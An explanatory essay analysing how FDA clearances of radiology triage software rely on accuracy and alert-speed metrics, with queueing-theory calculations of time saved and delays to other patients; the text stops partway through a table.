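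These clearances are defensible. An alert that catches two-thirds of blockages could help many patients if radiologists reading the same scans would catch half, and patients whose blockages it missed would still get their usual care. But a cleared device with low sensitivity can also make the next device look good. Harrison.ai chose Rapid NCCT Stroke as its predicate and argued that its own software posed less risk because it was more sensitive at all ten of its settings, including one where its sensitivity was 78.1%.

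Harrison.ai also concluded that its accuracy results established effective triage within a clinician's queue. This wording nearly matches the FDA's for product code QFM, although the device is under QAS.

### From accuracy to benefit

Getting from these results to a benefit for patients takes three premises:

1. The software flags diseased scans more often than non-diseased ones.
2. Radiologists read flagged scans sooner than they otherwise would.
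3. Patients with the disease do better when a radiologist reads their scans sooner.

A standalone test supports the first premise and can also show when software flags scans no better than chance. The other two premises need different evidence.

There is a case for using AUC to measure triage, because it describes how well the software's scores order a reading list. If a radiologist reads a day's mammograms in order of score, highest first, the AUC is the average share of normal exams that a cancer is read before. With an AUC of 0.951, a cancer would on average be read before 95% of the normal exams, compared with 50% in a random order.

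However, cmTriage doesn't show radiologists the score. It marks each exam "Suspicious" or leaves the field blank. If the radiologist reads the flagged exams first and the order within each group is random, the average share is

(sensitivity + specificity) / 2

At the default threshold, that is (93% + 76.3%) / 2, or about 85%. This is still a large improvement on 50%, but the AUC overstates what a radiologist gets from a yes-or-no flag.

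Even the 85% applies only if the radiologist sorts the list. CureMetrix left that decision to the radiologist, and cmTriage sends no alert. If a hospital installed the software but never sorted by the new column, it would save no time, and the accuracy results would be the same.

Whether the third premise holds depends on the disease. There is good evidence that stroke treatment works better when it starts earlier. Reading a screening mammogram a few hours sooner is unlikely to affect the cancer. A faster reading might help if it let the woman have further images taken before she left the clinic, but neither CureMetrix nor DeepHealth reported testing this.

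CureMetrix nevertheless concluded that its accuracy results and processing time together "establish effective triage" compared with the standard of care. That conclusion is the company's, since manufacturers write these summaries. The FDA itself decided that cmTriage was substantially equivalent to ContaCT. Still, it accepted a submission that largely lacked evidence for the second and third premises.

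### How many flags are correct?

In the earlier example of 1,000 head CTs, the share of correct flags fell when hemorrhages were rarer. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Yuba and Iwasaki list a sensitivity of 90.6% and a specificity of 89.9% for Aidoc's BriefCase for pulmonary embolism, from a test on 184 CT scans. Here is what those figures imply for 1,000 scans at two levels of prevalence:

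| | 15% prevalence | 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Clots flagged | 136 | 9 |
| Clots missed | 14 | 1 |
| False alarms | 86 | 100 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 61% | 8% |

The lower prevalence is plausible because clots also turn up on scans that doctors ordered for other reasons. Aidoc has a separate clearance for flagging clots on those scans, with nearly the same accuracy.

Software with a low predictive value can still speed up care. Flagged patients who have the disease move further forward when it is rare. At 15% prevalence, the software flags 222 of the 1,000 scans, so a flagged scan with a clot would on average be about 111th in line if the radiologist read all the flagged scans first. At 1% prevalence, it flags 109, and a flagged scan with a clot would on average be about 55th.

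But this assumes radiologists keep responding to flags when only one in 12 is correct. If they stop, the second premise fails even though sensitivity and specificity have not changed.

Mammography is a more extreme case. CureMetrix calculated that at a cancer rate of 0.5%, cmTriage would flag 24% of exams at its default threshold, or about 240 per 1,000 women, of whom about five would have cancer. CureMetrix also reported a stricter threshold with a sensitivity of 84.4%. At that threshold, cmTriage would flag 6.4% of exams, and about one flag in 15 would be a cancer.

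### Accuracy is easier to carry between hospitals

Defenders of standalone testing can reply that accuracy depends mostly on the software, while time saved depends mostly on the hospital. Petrick and colleagues write that time savings are hard to quantify because clinical environments vary so much, and Harrison.ai likewise wrote that the time its device saves will vary greatly between institutions. Petrick and colleagues add that standalone results allow the FDA to compare devices from different manufacturers.

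This is a good reason to measure accuracy before clearance, and some evidence supports the contrast between accuracy and time saved. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (2025) counted eight FDA-cleared triage devices for clots in the lungs, all with reported sensitivity and specificity above 80%. It also found that the time a device saved depended on how the radiologists organized their work.

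But accuracy does not carry over perfectly from the test set to a hospital either. Sensitivity can fall if the hospital's patients have smaller clots than those in the test set, or if its scanners produce noisier images. Yuba and Iwasaki name two triage devices for spinal fractures, one from Aidoc and one from Zebra Medical Vision, that performed worse than expected in clinical use after clearance.

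The reply also doesn't support the second premise. Variation in time saved between hospitals doesn't make accuracy a measure of time saved. A manufacturer could measure accuracy once and then use a simulator like the FDA's to estimate the time saved at different hospitals. The estimate would still need checking against real hospitals, but it would at least address the regulation's example of effective triage.

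## Time to notification: what the clock measures

Manufacturers usually also report time to notification, which is how quickly their software sends an alert. *Artificial Intelligence-based Software*, a handbook chapter from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, lists it with sensitivity, specificity and AUC among the things companies measure by testing the software alone. Measuring it doesn't require a clinician to open the images, whereas measuring improved time to review, the regulation's example, does.

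### Three versions of the metric

Time to notification is most useful when measured from the end of the scan until a clinician receives the alert, because the patient's delay begins when the scan ends. Viz.ai measured it this way for ContaCT when it calculated the 51-minute difference from usual care.

A narrower version starts only when the software begins to collect the images. Aidoc uses this receipt-to-alert time for BriefCase. According to Innolitics, Aidoc's summary for the first BriefCase device, which flags brain bleeding, lists the timed steps: getting the exam, removing the patient's identity, uploading the images to the cloud, analyzing them and sending a notification to the radiologist's worklist application.

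The narrowest measure of time to notification is processing time. According to Innolitics, DeepHealth reported that Saige-Q took a median of 15.5 seconds to process 2D mammograms and 196.8 seconds to process 3D ones.

Suppose a scan ends at 10:00 and the images reach the software at 10:06. The analysis runs from 10:07 to 10:09, and the alert arrives at 10:10. The scan-to-alert time is ten minutes, the receipt-to-alert time is four minutes and the processing time is two minutes. A hospital comparing two products needs to know which of these times each manufacturer reported.

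Some summaries don't define when the measured interval starts or ends. In two of them, Annalise-AI, the company named on earlier filings for Annalise Enterprise, reported a "triage turn-around time" of 81.6 seconds for brain bleeding (FDA, 2023) and 42.3 seconds for chest X-rays (FDA, 2025). The term is also easy to confuse with report turnaround time, which includes the radiologist's work.

### Clearance summaries from 2018 to 2026

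BriefCase is a useful series because Aidoc has submitted new versions to the FDA for the same conditions. Its second device, for pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung arteries), appears in Innolitics' *BriefCase*. The table also includes devices from three other companies. All times are in minutes. They are means, except for Saige-Q's, which are medians.

| Clearance | Clock start and stop | Comparator | Software's time | Published by |
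|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2018, BriefCase, brain bleeding | Getting the exam to alert in worklist | Usual care, scan to exam opened: 72.6 | 4.5 | Innolitics |
| Mar 2019, cmTriage, mammograms | Not defined; includes returning the result | "Clinical operational expectations" | 3.4 | FDA |
| Apr 2019, BriefCase, pulmonary embolism | Getting the exam to alert in worklist | Usual care, scan to exam opened: 64.1 | 3.9 | Innolitics |
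| Dec 2019, BriefCase, blocked brain artery | Getting the exam to alert in worklist | Predicate | 3.8 | Innolitics |
| Aug 2020, BriefCase, incidental embolism | Getting the exam to alert in worklist | Usual care, scan to exam opened: 223.3 | 4.7 | Innolitics |
| Apr 2021, Saige-Q, mammograms | Processing only | Clinical expectations | 0.3 (2D), 3.3 (3D) | Innolitics |
| Apr 2023, Annalise, brain bleeding | Not stated | Predicate's published time, not repeated | 1.4 | FDA |
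| Jul 2024, BriefCase, pulmonary embolism | Getting the exam to alert in desktop application | Predicate: 1.3 | 0.4 | FDA |
| Feb 2025, BriefCase, incidental embolism | Getting the exam to alert in desktop application | Predicate: 4.7 | 0.7 | FDA |
| Apr 2025, Annalise, chest X-rays | Not stated | Predicate's published time, not repeated | 0.7 | FDA |
| May 2026, BriefCase, blocked brain artery | Start not stated; stops at entry in worklist | Predicate: 2.2 | 1.1 | FDA |

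An incidental embolism is a clot on a scan that a doctor ordered for another reason.

In the three usual-care comparisons, Aidoc stopped the usual-care clock when a radiologist first opened the exam, but stopped BriefCase's clock when the alert arrived. For brain bleeding, Aidoc calculated a mean saving of 68.1 minutes on the stated assumption that the radiologist who receives the alert "acts on it immediately". Viz.ai's comparison for ContaCT used the same endpoint, notification, for both sides.

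The starting points may also differ. Aidoc timed usual care from the patient's scan, while BriefCase's time to notification includes the time to "get" the exam. If that time excludes a six-minute delay before the images become available, the real saving is six minutes smaller than reported.

A few very long waits also raised the averages. For incidental embolism, the mean saving was 220.9 minutes but the median was 63.2, so a hospital would probably save well under three hours on a typical incidental clot. (The mean should be 218.6 if both times came from the same 63 cases, as Aidoc reported, but the discrepancy is trivial compared with the confidence interval of 122 to 320 minutes.)

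### Did the comparator change?

The usual-care comparisons in the table date from 2018 to 2020. Since then, Aidoc and Annalise-AI have compared their software with a predicate device, and DeepHealth has relied on clinical expectations.

The best evidence that the comparison changed comes from conditions for which Aidoc filed more than once. For pulmonary embolism, it compared BriefCase with usual care in 2019 and with a predicate in 2024. It made the same change for incidental embolism between 2020 and 2025. For neck fractures, Innolitics reports that in 2019 Aidoc compared its alert time with the usual time to open an exam. RYOrtho's *FDA Clears 1st Artificial Intelligence System to Flag CT Images* (2019) gives that alert time as 3.9 minutes. By 2024 the alert took 15.1 seconds and the criterion was comparability with the predicate, according to Innolitics.

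The practice did not change on a single date. In December 2019, Aidoc compared its software for blocked brain arteries with a predicate device, but eight months later it went back to a comparison with usual care for incidental embolism. According to Innolitics, one later summary for incidental embolism still cited the old usual-care figures. Innolitics also reports that Aidoc supplied no new clinical data for another modification of BriefCase and relied on six earlier summaries. At least four of those included a comparison with usual care.

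There is less evidence for other manufacturers. The maker of CINA-CSpine, another device for neck fractures, compared the device's notification time with the one reported for its predicate, according to Innolitics. The two mammography companies had no measured comparator. The category has well over a hundred clearances, so a handful of summaries is too few to establish how common the change was.

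In the 2025 summary for incidental embolism, Aidoc gave the predicate's time as 282 seconds, with a confidence interval of 264 to 306 seconds, a median of 300 seconds and a sample of 63. Converted to minutes, these are the figures from the 2020 study. Aidoc repeated the software's half of the old comparison but left out the 223-minute wait that had made 4.7 minutes look valuable.

The 2025 table also lists the predicate's figure as "processing time", although it is apparently still the 2020 study's measurement, which covered every step from getting the exam to sending the alert.

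### How substantial equivalence could produce the change

None of the summaries explains why manufacturers dropped the comparison with usual care. A plausible reason is that a later manufacturer can rely on a predicate in its 510(k), so it doesn't have to show again that an early alert is useful.

A manufacturer can therefore infer a new device's time saving from its predicate's. If the predicate sent alerts within minutes, when radiologists would otherwise have taken an hour to open the scan, a new device that is at least as fast should save as much time. Aidoc made this argument as early as April 2019, although it still collected new usual-care data. It concluded that both versions of BriefCase reduced time to opening to several minutes and so made a similar contribution. In 2024 it wrote that clinicians "may have the same benefit in time saving" as with the predicate, but did not estimate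 the saving.

One good argument for not measuring usual care again is that the time a radiologist takes to open a scan without an alert depends on the hospital. If Aidoc changes its algorithm but not its users or the kind of scan, measuring those times again adds no information about the new algorithm. The records are also hard to get. In the 2018 study, Aidoc had opening times for roughly two-thirds of the cases that BriefCase had correctly flagged. These 59 cases came from only two of the three sites.

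The inheritance argument is weaker when the predicate is for a different disease. Aidoc's December 2019 device flags blocked brain arteries, but the company chose the version of BriefCase that flags brain bleeding as its primary predicate. The two send alerts at about the same speed, but hospitals may prioritize the two kinds of scan differently. If a radiologist opens a suspected-stroke scan at once but leaves a routine head CT for an hour, equally fast alerts would save very different amounts of time.

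ContaCT, the secondary predicate, did have usual-care data for blocked brain arteries. But ContaCT alerts a specialist, whereas BriefCase alerts a radiologist, who then has to contact one. Aidoc acknowledged this difference and, according to Innolitics, wrote that it was also relevant to estimate the time to opening, using a "worst-case assumption for responding". If the assumption was realistic, this estimate would be closer to the regulation's example than alert speed alone.

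Even a valid comparison with a predicate may have little bearing on patients. The 2025 device for incidental embolism was seven times as fast as its predicate, an improvement of about four minutes, yet Aidoc called the two times "similar". That makes sense if any notification within several minutes is soon enough, and the improvement was less than 2% of the mean saving in the 2020 study. The comparison therefore served more as a check that notification time stayed under a generous limit than as a test of whether the new device saved additional time.

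In the latest BriefCase clearance, too, speed improved without an apparent improvement in the algorithm. Aidoc described the algorithm for blocked brain arteries as identical to the predicate's, except that it accepts an additional type of scan, yet time to notification fell from 2.23 minutes to 1.09. Aidoc doesn't explain the gain, but it may have come from the surrounding system, since the newer version also works with a separate platform for transferring images.

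### An ignored alert and an empty queue

For an alert sent to a radiologist, the time saved for one correctly flagged patient is:

time saved = W − (D + N + R), or zero if the result is negative

W is the time from the scan until the radiologist would have opened the images without an alert. D is the delay before the software starts to collect the images, N is the receipt-to-alert time, and R is the time from the alert until the radiologist opens the images. Most of the summaries in the table report N or a part of it. Aidoc also estimated W in its usual-care studies, but assumed R was zero.

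Suppose the software receives the images immediately after the scan and sends an alert one minute later, but nobody opens the images for another 40 minutes. The radiologist then sees them 41 minutes after the scan. In Aidoc's study of brain bleeding, the median time to opening without an alert was also 41 minutes, so such an alert would have saved no time for about half of those patients.

Patients with longer waits would still benefit. Someone who would have waited the mean of 72.6 minutes would save about 32 minutes, or nearly 72 if the radiologist responded to the notification immediately. The time to notification would be one minute in both cases.

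Now suppose the software takes ten minutes to send an alert, but there is no queue and the radiologist opens every scan within two minutes. The alert saves no time because the radiologist has already seen the images. If the manufacturer cuts the ten minutes to three, the device notifies much faster than its predicate but still saves no time. Cutting it to one minute could save at most one minute per patient.

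Elsewhere, the same ten-minute alert would save 213 minutes for an incidental embolism that would otherwise wait 223, if the radiologist responded immediately. A slow device can therefore save far more time in a hospital with long waits than a fast device can in a hospital with none.

Time to notification better reflects the intended benefit when the software alerts a specialist directly. Even with no queue, if the radiologist needs 15 minutes to read the scan and call the specialist, an alert at 10 minutes reaches the specialist five minutes sooner.

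### Why speed is worth testing

Time to notification is a practical premarket test, partly because it is fairly reproducible. In the 2018 BriefCase study, the 95% confidence interval for the software's mean time was 4.1 to 4.8 minutes, compared with 45 to 100 minutes for usual care. Annalise-AI measured its brain-bleeding software on 277 positive scans and obtained an interval of 80.3 to 82.9 seconds. A bench test like this could also detect a software update that made processing much slower.

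The manufacturer also controls much of the time to notification. It can choose a faster server or a more efficient algorithm, but it can't hire more radiologists for its customers. It has less control when the images travel over a hospital's network. CureMetrix sensibly stated the network speeds behind cmTriage's 3.35 minutes, which were 10 megabits per second for uploads and 37 for downloads. Aidoc's recent times for BriefCase likewise apply when the software works with a compatible platform for transferring images.

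Triage software can help only if its alert arrives before the radiologist opens the scan, so the FDA has good reason to expect a limit on alert time, especially for emergencies. The right limit depends on the use. A three-minute wait for an alert hardly matters for a screening mammogram that will not be read until the next day, but it could be too long for a stroke scan that a radiologist opens immediately.

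An average alone cannot show that a device meets such a limit. In the 2025 BriefCase study, the mean was 40.2 seconds, with a 95% confidence interval of 36.9 to 43.5. This interval describes uncertainty about the mean, not the range within which 95% of alerts arrived. Individual times varied much more. The interval and the sample size of 243 imply a standard deviation of about 26 seconds. A hospital would find it more useful to know the share of alerts sent within a set time, such as two or five minutes. That share should account for scans that never produce a result because of a network fault or software failure, since leaving them out would make an unreliable system look fast.

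The sample of timed scans needs a clear definition. Aidoc wrote that it measured the 2025 time on correctly flagged scans. Its accuracy results imply about 221 of those, but the timing table lists 243, which is the total when the roughly 22 false alarms are included. In 2024 it again described the sample as correctly flagged scans, but the table listed the full test set of 499. These discrepancies probably make little difference to the mean, but they make the metric harder to reproduce.

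Even a device that is both fast and accurate can save no time, because neither test measures W or R.

Annalise-AI reported its bench results under the heading "triage effectiveness". The FDA's labeling requirement gives improved time to review as an example of triage effectiveness, but these results show only that the software finished its work in 81.6 or 42.3 seconds. To estimate the improvement in time to review, the company would also need to know how long patients would have waited without the alert and how soon clinicians open flagged scans.

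## Waiting time in the reading queue: the FDA's model

FDA scientists built a model to estimate how long patients wait for a radiologist with and without triage software. They used queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting in line, with scans as customers and radiologists as servers.

The work started with *Evaluation of CADt Devices Using Queueing Theory*, an abstract for an FDA science meeting in which Samuelson, Chen and colleagues (2021) wrote that triage devices were becoming common while questions remained about how to assess them rigorously. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2022) presented the first paper on the model at a medical imaging conference. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2024) describe the model more fully in a journal article, *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms*. The group's free software, QuCAD, runs the calculations.

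### What goes in and what comes out

| Input | Meaning | Values in the 2024 article's main example |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival rate | Scans joining the queue per hour | Varied |
| Reading time | Average minutes per scan | 10 |
| Radiologists | Number reading from the queue | 1 or 2 |
| Prevalence | Share of scans with the disease | 10% |
| Sensitivity | Share of diseased scans flagged | 95% |
| Specificity | Share of non-diseased scans left unflagged | 89% |

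The sensitivity and specificity are averages for 82 cleared devices. Thompson and colleagues collected the figures by hand from the FDA's summaries. A user can also add a share of urgent scans that a physician wants read at once. These go ahead of all other scans.

The first three inputs combine into utilization, the share of reading capacity in use:

u = arrival rate × mean reading time / number of radiologists

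If 4.8 scans arrive per hour and each takes ten minutes to read, one radiologist has 48 minutes of work per hour, so u is 0.8. If u were above 1, the queue would grow without limit.

The model's output is the mean time saved for patients with the disease, calculated as their average wait without the software minus their average wait with it. The mean includes patients whose disease the software misses, whereas Viz.ai's 51-minute figure for ContaCT covered only patients whose blockage the software had found. For a device that flags scans at random, the output would be zero.

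QuCAD calculates the averages from equations and checks them by simulation, which also provides the confidence intervals. The simulation generates scans at random and places each one in two queues, one with triage software and one without, with the same reading time in both. In the 2024 article, a full run consisted of 200 simulations of about 2,000 patients each.

### Why scans wait at all

With u at 0.8, the radiologist has nothing to read for a fifth of the time, yet scans still wait. If a scan arrived exactly every 12.5 minutes and each took exactly ten minutes to read, none would wait. Queues form because several scans sometimes arrive close together or one takes unusually long to read.

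The model assumes that scans arrive independently at a constant average rate (a Poisson process), so the time since the last arrival does not help predict when the next scan will arrive.

It also assumes that reading times follow an exponential distribution, with many short readings and a few very long ones. About 39% of readings take less than half the average time, and about 14% take more than twice the average. The distribution is memoryless, so if the average is ten minutes, a reading in progress will take another ten minutes on average, however long the radiologist has already spent on it. This is an odd way to describe a person reading a scan, but it makes the equations much easier to solve.

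### Finish the current scan or interrupt it?

A flagged scan may arrive while the radiologist is reading an unflagged one. Under a non-interrupting rule, the radiologist finishes the current scan before opening the flagged one. Under an interrupting rule, the radiologist stops at once, reads the flagged scan and later resumes the first where they left off.

QuCAD uses the interrupting rule, although Thompson and colleagues acknowledged that some radiologists may prefer to finish what they are reading. They wrote that evaluations of triage devices assume an immediate response, "maximizing the time-saving benefits to the diseased patient images". QuCAD's estimates are therefore closer to a best case than to a forecast of ordinary practice. Aidoc made a similar assumption in its comparisons of BriefCase with usual care.

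A newer tool from the same group, which also handles several devices at once, lets the user choose either rule, according to the FDA.

### The formulas for one radiologist

For the non-interrupting case, let m be the mean reading time, u the utilization and f the share of scans that the software flags. Suppose that flagged and unflagged scans take equally long to read.

Without triage software, a new scan finds the radiologist busy with probability u. The reading in progress then takes another m minutes on average, so it contributes um to the average wait. The new scan also has to wait for the scans already in the queue. By Little's law, the average number of scans in a queue equals the arrival rate times the average wait, W. Each takes m minutes to read, and the arrival rate times m is u, so the queue adds uW:

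W = um + uW, which gives W = um / (1 − u)

With triage software, a flagged scan still has to wait for the current reading to finish. After that, it waits only for other flagged scans, which arrive at f times the overall rate:

W(flagged) = um + uf × W(flagged), which gives W(flagged) = um / (1 − uf)

An unflagged scan has to wait for the current reading, the flagged scans in the queue and the unflagged scans ahead of it. It also waits for any flagged scans that arrive later and overtake it. The first two delays add up to W(flagged), and the other two add up to u × W(unflagged):

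W(unflagged) = W(flagged) + u × W(unflagged), which gives W(unflagged) = um / [(1 − uf)(1 − u)]

The general non-interrupting formulas in the preprint by Mastrianni and colleagues reduce to these when there is only one device. (A simpler pair under the preprint's non-interrupting heading actually gives the interrupting result, so a reader checking the algebra should use the general ones.)

The mean wait of diseased patients is an average of the two waits with software, weighted by sensitivity:

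W(diseased) = sensitivity × W(flagged) + (1 − sensitivity) × W(unflagged)

### A quiet department and a busy one

Suppose readings take ten minutes on average, 10% of scans show the disease, and sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. The software correctly flags 9% of all scans and wrongly flags another 9%, so f is 0.18. The table compares a quiet department that receives 1.8 scans per hour with a busy one that receives 4.8.

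| Mean wait in minutes | Quiet (u = 0.3) | Busy (u = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Without software | 4.3 | 40.0 |
| Flagged scans | 3.2 | 9.3 |
| Unflagged scans | 4.5 | 46.7 |
| Diseased patients, with software | 3.3 | 13.1 |
| **Time saved for diseased patients** | **1.0** | **26.9** |

The same software saves 27 minutes in the busier department and one minute in the quieter one. In the quieter department, 70% of scans arrive when the radiologist is free, so no software can get them read sooner.

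In the busy department, flagged patients wait an average of 9.3 minutes, eight of them for the radiologist to finish the scan already being read. Under the interrupting rule, their wait falls to 1.7 minutes, and the mean saving for diseased patients rises from 26.9 minutes to 33.6. Interrupting multiplies the saving by 1/u, or 1.25 at this workload, which matches the ratio in the simulations by Mastrianni and colleagues. The ratio is larger in the quiet department, but the saving there is still only about three minutes.

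Time saved measures how much the software shortens the wait, and the software can shorten it most where the queue is worst. A department with a large saving may therefore still serve its patients poorly. Diseased patients in the busy department wait 13 minutes with the software, three times as long as patients in the quiet department wait without it.

### Workload against accuracy

Combining the formulas shows how much each factor contributes under the non-interrupting rule:

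time saved = m × [u² / (1 − u)] × (1 − prevalence) × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) / (1 − uf)

Accuracy affects the model's result mainly through sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0 for random flagging and 1 for a perfect device. The workload term, u² / (1 − u), where u is utilization, has no upper limit. It is about 0.13 when u is 0.3, 3.2 when u is 0.8 and 8.1 when u is 0.9.

The next table gives the minutes saved at different levels of accuracy, with the same prevalence and reading time as before.

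| Sensitivity / specificity | u = 0.3 | u = 0.8 | u = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 70% | 0.5 | 15.8 | 42.0 |
| 90% / 90% | 1.0 | 26.9 | 69.6 |
| 90% / 95% | 1.0 | 27.4 | 70.5 |
| 95% / 90% | 1.0 | 28.7 | 74.3 |
| 100% / 100% | 1.2 | 31.3 | 80.1 |

Raising specificity from 90% to 95% in the busy department halves false alarms but saves diseased patients only another half minute on average. A flagged scan rarely has another flagged scan ahead of it, so removing false alarms hardly shortens its wait. Raising sensitivity by five percentage points saves diseased patients an average of 1.8 minutes, because each additional one the software flags waits about 9 minutes instead of 47.

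Over this range, workload affects the time saved far more than the device's accuracy does. Increasing the workload from 4.8 to 5.4 scans per hour adds 43 minutes to the saving, about ten times as much as replacing the 90% device with a perfect one. A device with 70% sensitivity and specificity, which would miss the 80% goal common among QAS manufacturers, saves far more time in the busy department than a perfect device saves in the quiet one.

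Accuracy still matters when a hospital chooses between devices, since its workload is the same whichever one it buys. But without considering its workload, a hospital can infer very little from a device's accuracy about how many minutes the device would save.

A simulation that did not assume exponentially distributed times, *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues, 2020), supports this. It modeled a university hospital in Hamburg, using the intervals between X-rays and between reports in records of 1,408 examinations. The software ranked X-rays by the urgency of eight possible findings, with pneumothorax first, and detected pneumothorax with a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 95%.

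In the simulation, the mean report turnaround time for pneumothorax fell from 80.1 minutes to 35.6. Perfect software would have cut it to 30.3, so the imperfect version achieved almost 90% of the possible saving. But the longest turnaround for a pneumothorax rose from 890 minutes to 1,178, because the software sent some missed cases to the back of the list. QuCAD's main output is a mean, which can improve even when a few patients with the disease wait much longer.

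### Results for several radiologists

Thompson and colleagues found that triage software saves more time with one radiologist than with two at the same utilization. An earlier poster by Thompson, Samuelson and colleagues, *Evaluation of Computed-Aided Triage (CADt) Devices Using Queueing Theory*, also covers three radiologists and concludes that the devices help most in a busy, short-staffed department.

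The non-interrupting formulas can show the size of this effect. With N radiologists, um in each formula becomes Cm/N, where C is the probability that all N are busy. The table is for the 90% device at a utilization of 0.8.

| Radiologists | Wait without software (min) | Diseased patients' wait with software (min) | Time saved (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 13.1 | 26.9 |
| 2 | 17.8 | 5.8 | 12.0 |
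| 3 | 10.8 | 3.5 | 7.3 |

Each radiologist is equally busy in all three rows, so the department with three radiologists handles three times as many scans as a department with one. Its waits are shorter because a new scan can go to whichever radiologist finishes first. A large hospital may therefore gain little from triage software even if its radiologists are busy 80% of the time.

Hiring a second radiologist to read the same number of scans has a much greater effect. Utilization falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and the mean wait falls from 40 minutes to about two for both flagged and unflagged patients. This adds the cost of a radiologist's salary, but the comparison shows that much of the software's benefit depends on a shortage of readers.

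Other inputs made less difference in the 2024 article. At a utilization of 0.8, prevalence had only a small effect on the time saved. The saving was about the same whether none or half of the scans were urgent cases that went to the front of the queue. It was larger when non-diseased scans took longer to read than diseased ones, because non-diseased scans make up most of the queue and delay the scans behind them.

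One of the article's main figures appears to be wrong. According to the text, the saving rises from about two minutes at a utilization of 0.3 to "about an hour" at 0.8. The same sentence is in the 2023 preprint by Thompson and colleagues. But with one radiologist and ten-minute readings, patients at 0.8 wait an average of only 40 minutes without the software, so it can't save them an hour on average. A chart in the article shows a saving of roughly 36 minutes for the same device, and the interrupting formula gives about the same figure. At 0.3, the formula gives 3.4 minutes.

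### QuCAD's official status

The FDA lists QuCAD in its catalog of regulatory science tools, methods its laboratories develop to help assess new devices. The agency published the description on September 27, 2023, according to *QuCAD* (2023), the tool's record in the Zenodo research archive.

In that description, *QuCAD*, the FDA names both triage product codes, QAS and QFM, and says that understanding the time saved in realistic situations is "important to provide evidence of effective triage". This supports the view that accuracy alone is an incomplete measure of triage software, and it fits the text of the regulation better than the QFM database entry does.

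Listing a tool in the FDA's *Regulatory Science Tools Catalog* does not make it a requirement. On the catalog's front page, the agency warns manufacturers that it has not qualified these tools as Medical Device Development Tools, a formal status for tools it has evaluated for a stated use. It also hasn't judged whether any of them is suitable for a specific use. A manufacturer that wants to include a QuCAD estimate in its submission can ask the FDA for feedback first, but it would still have to justify the method and the inputs.

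In practice, the FDA doesn't insist on such an estimate either. In July 2024, ten months after publishing QuCAD, it cleared a version of Aidoc's BriefCase. Aidoc had compared the software's alert speed with that of a predicate device but had not estimated the time saved.

### Should modeled time count as evidence for clearance?

A modeled estimate of waiting time is closer to the regulation's example, improved time to review, than accuracy or alert speed is. It compares waiting times with and without the software, and the regulation allows a manufacturer to produce it before any hospital has installed the device. The model can also show where a device would be nearly useless, which can't be determined from a sensitivity of 95% alone.

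The first objection to the model is that little of its estimate comes from the device. Only sensitivity and specificity describe the software, while the other inputs describe a hospital's patients and radiologists. Processing time isn't an input, so two devices with the same accuracy get the same estimate for a given hospital even if one sends alerts in 30 seconds and the other takes ten minutes. The model only converts the results of an accuracy test into minutes, and evidence of the device's alert speed has to come from a separate test.

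That translation depends on the assumptions, and some are better supported than others. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, which also tested QuCAD's predictions against hospital records, found that exponential curves fitted the intervals between scans at a Chicago hospital almost perfectly. Reading times were harder to establish because the hospital's system recorded when a radiologist closed an exam but not when they opened it. The researchers estimated reading times from the interval between one closing and the next, but only for residents, because senior radiologists often did other work in between.

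How much reading times vary can matter as much as their average. If every reading took exactly ten minutes, all the non-interrupting waits would be half as long, and the saving in the busy department would fall from 26.9 minutes to 13.5. Real reading times probably vary less than an exponential distribution in some departments and more in others, so the model could overestimate or underestimate the time saved.

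Thompson and colleagues argue that some complications, such as radiologists reading faster when there is a backlog, largely cancel out because they affect the queue equally with and without the software. This seems too optimistic for faster reading, which shortens the queue and leaves less waiting time for the software to save. If the average reading time in the busy department fell from 10 minutes to 8.75, utilization would drop to 0.7 and the time saved to about 12 minutes.

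A manufacturer could also choose inputs that favor its device. The 90% device saves one minute at a utilization of 0.3 and 70 minutes at 0.9, and both workloads are possible. Inputs chosen honestly can also mislead. If a department spends half its hours at 0.3 and half at 0.8, entering the average, 0.55, gives a saving of about 5 minutes. Calculating the two periods separately gives about 20 minutes per diseased patient, provided each period lasts long enough for the queue to settle. The second figure is higher because most patients arrive in the busy period, when the device saves much more time.

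Even with access to the hospital's records, the Chicago team couldn't tell from the timestamps how many radiologists were available, so it ran the model with two to five. It found that small changes in the inputs could change the conclusion. The team wrote that time savings "may not occur in every clinical scenario", as quoted in Radiology Business' *AI triage software significantly reduces radiology report turnaround times, with a caveat*.

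The FDA could stop manufacturers from presenting only their most flattering estimates by asking all of them for results at the same few workloads, under both the interrupting and non-interrupting rules. Hospitals could then look up the result closest to their own situation, though each estimate would still depend on the conditions assumed.

Even with standard workloads, the model's estimate of time saved depends on the order in which radiologists read scans. It assumes that without triage software, they read all but urgent cases in order of arrival. If they already pick out likely emergencies from the physician's notes, patients with the disease wait less than the model assumes, and the software saves them less time. Baltruschat and colleagues write that many institutions still read in order of arrival, and that physicians' urgency labels are often incomplete or ambiguous. The assumption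 is therefore reasonable for some hospitals, but a manufacturer can't assume it holds everywhere.

Radiologists may not always follow the reordered queue. If they gave priority to only half of the flagged scans, chosen at random, the saving in the busy department would fall from 26.9 minutes to 12.4. QuCAD has no input for this, but a user can simulate it by halving both the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate. For this device, that means entering a sensitivity of 45% and a specificity of 95%.

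## Delays imposed on other patients

QuCAD's main output is the time saved for patients with the disease the triage software is designed to detect. Most other patients in the same queue wait longer because of the software.

### Where the saved minutes come from

Triage software changes the order in which radiologists read scans but doesn't reduce the amount of work. In the head CT example at the start, one patient's scan was read 30 minutes sooner, and the three patients moved behind them each waited ten minutes longer. This happens all day in a busy queue, but if flagged and unflagged scans take equally long to read, the average wait across all patients doesn't change.

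The one-radiologist department from the previous section shows which patients wait less with the software and which wait longer. Readings take ten minutes, utilization is 0.8, 10% of scans show the disease, and sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. Without the software, every group waits 40 minutes on average.

| Group | Scans per 1,000 | Mean wait with software (min) | Change per patient (min) | Total change (min) |
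|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased, flagged | 90 | 9.3 | −30.7 | −2,759 |
| Diseased, missed | 10 | 46.7 | +6.7 | +67 |
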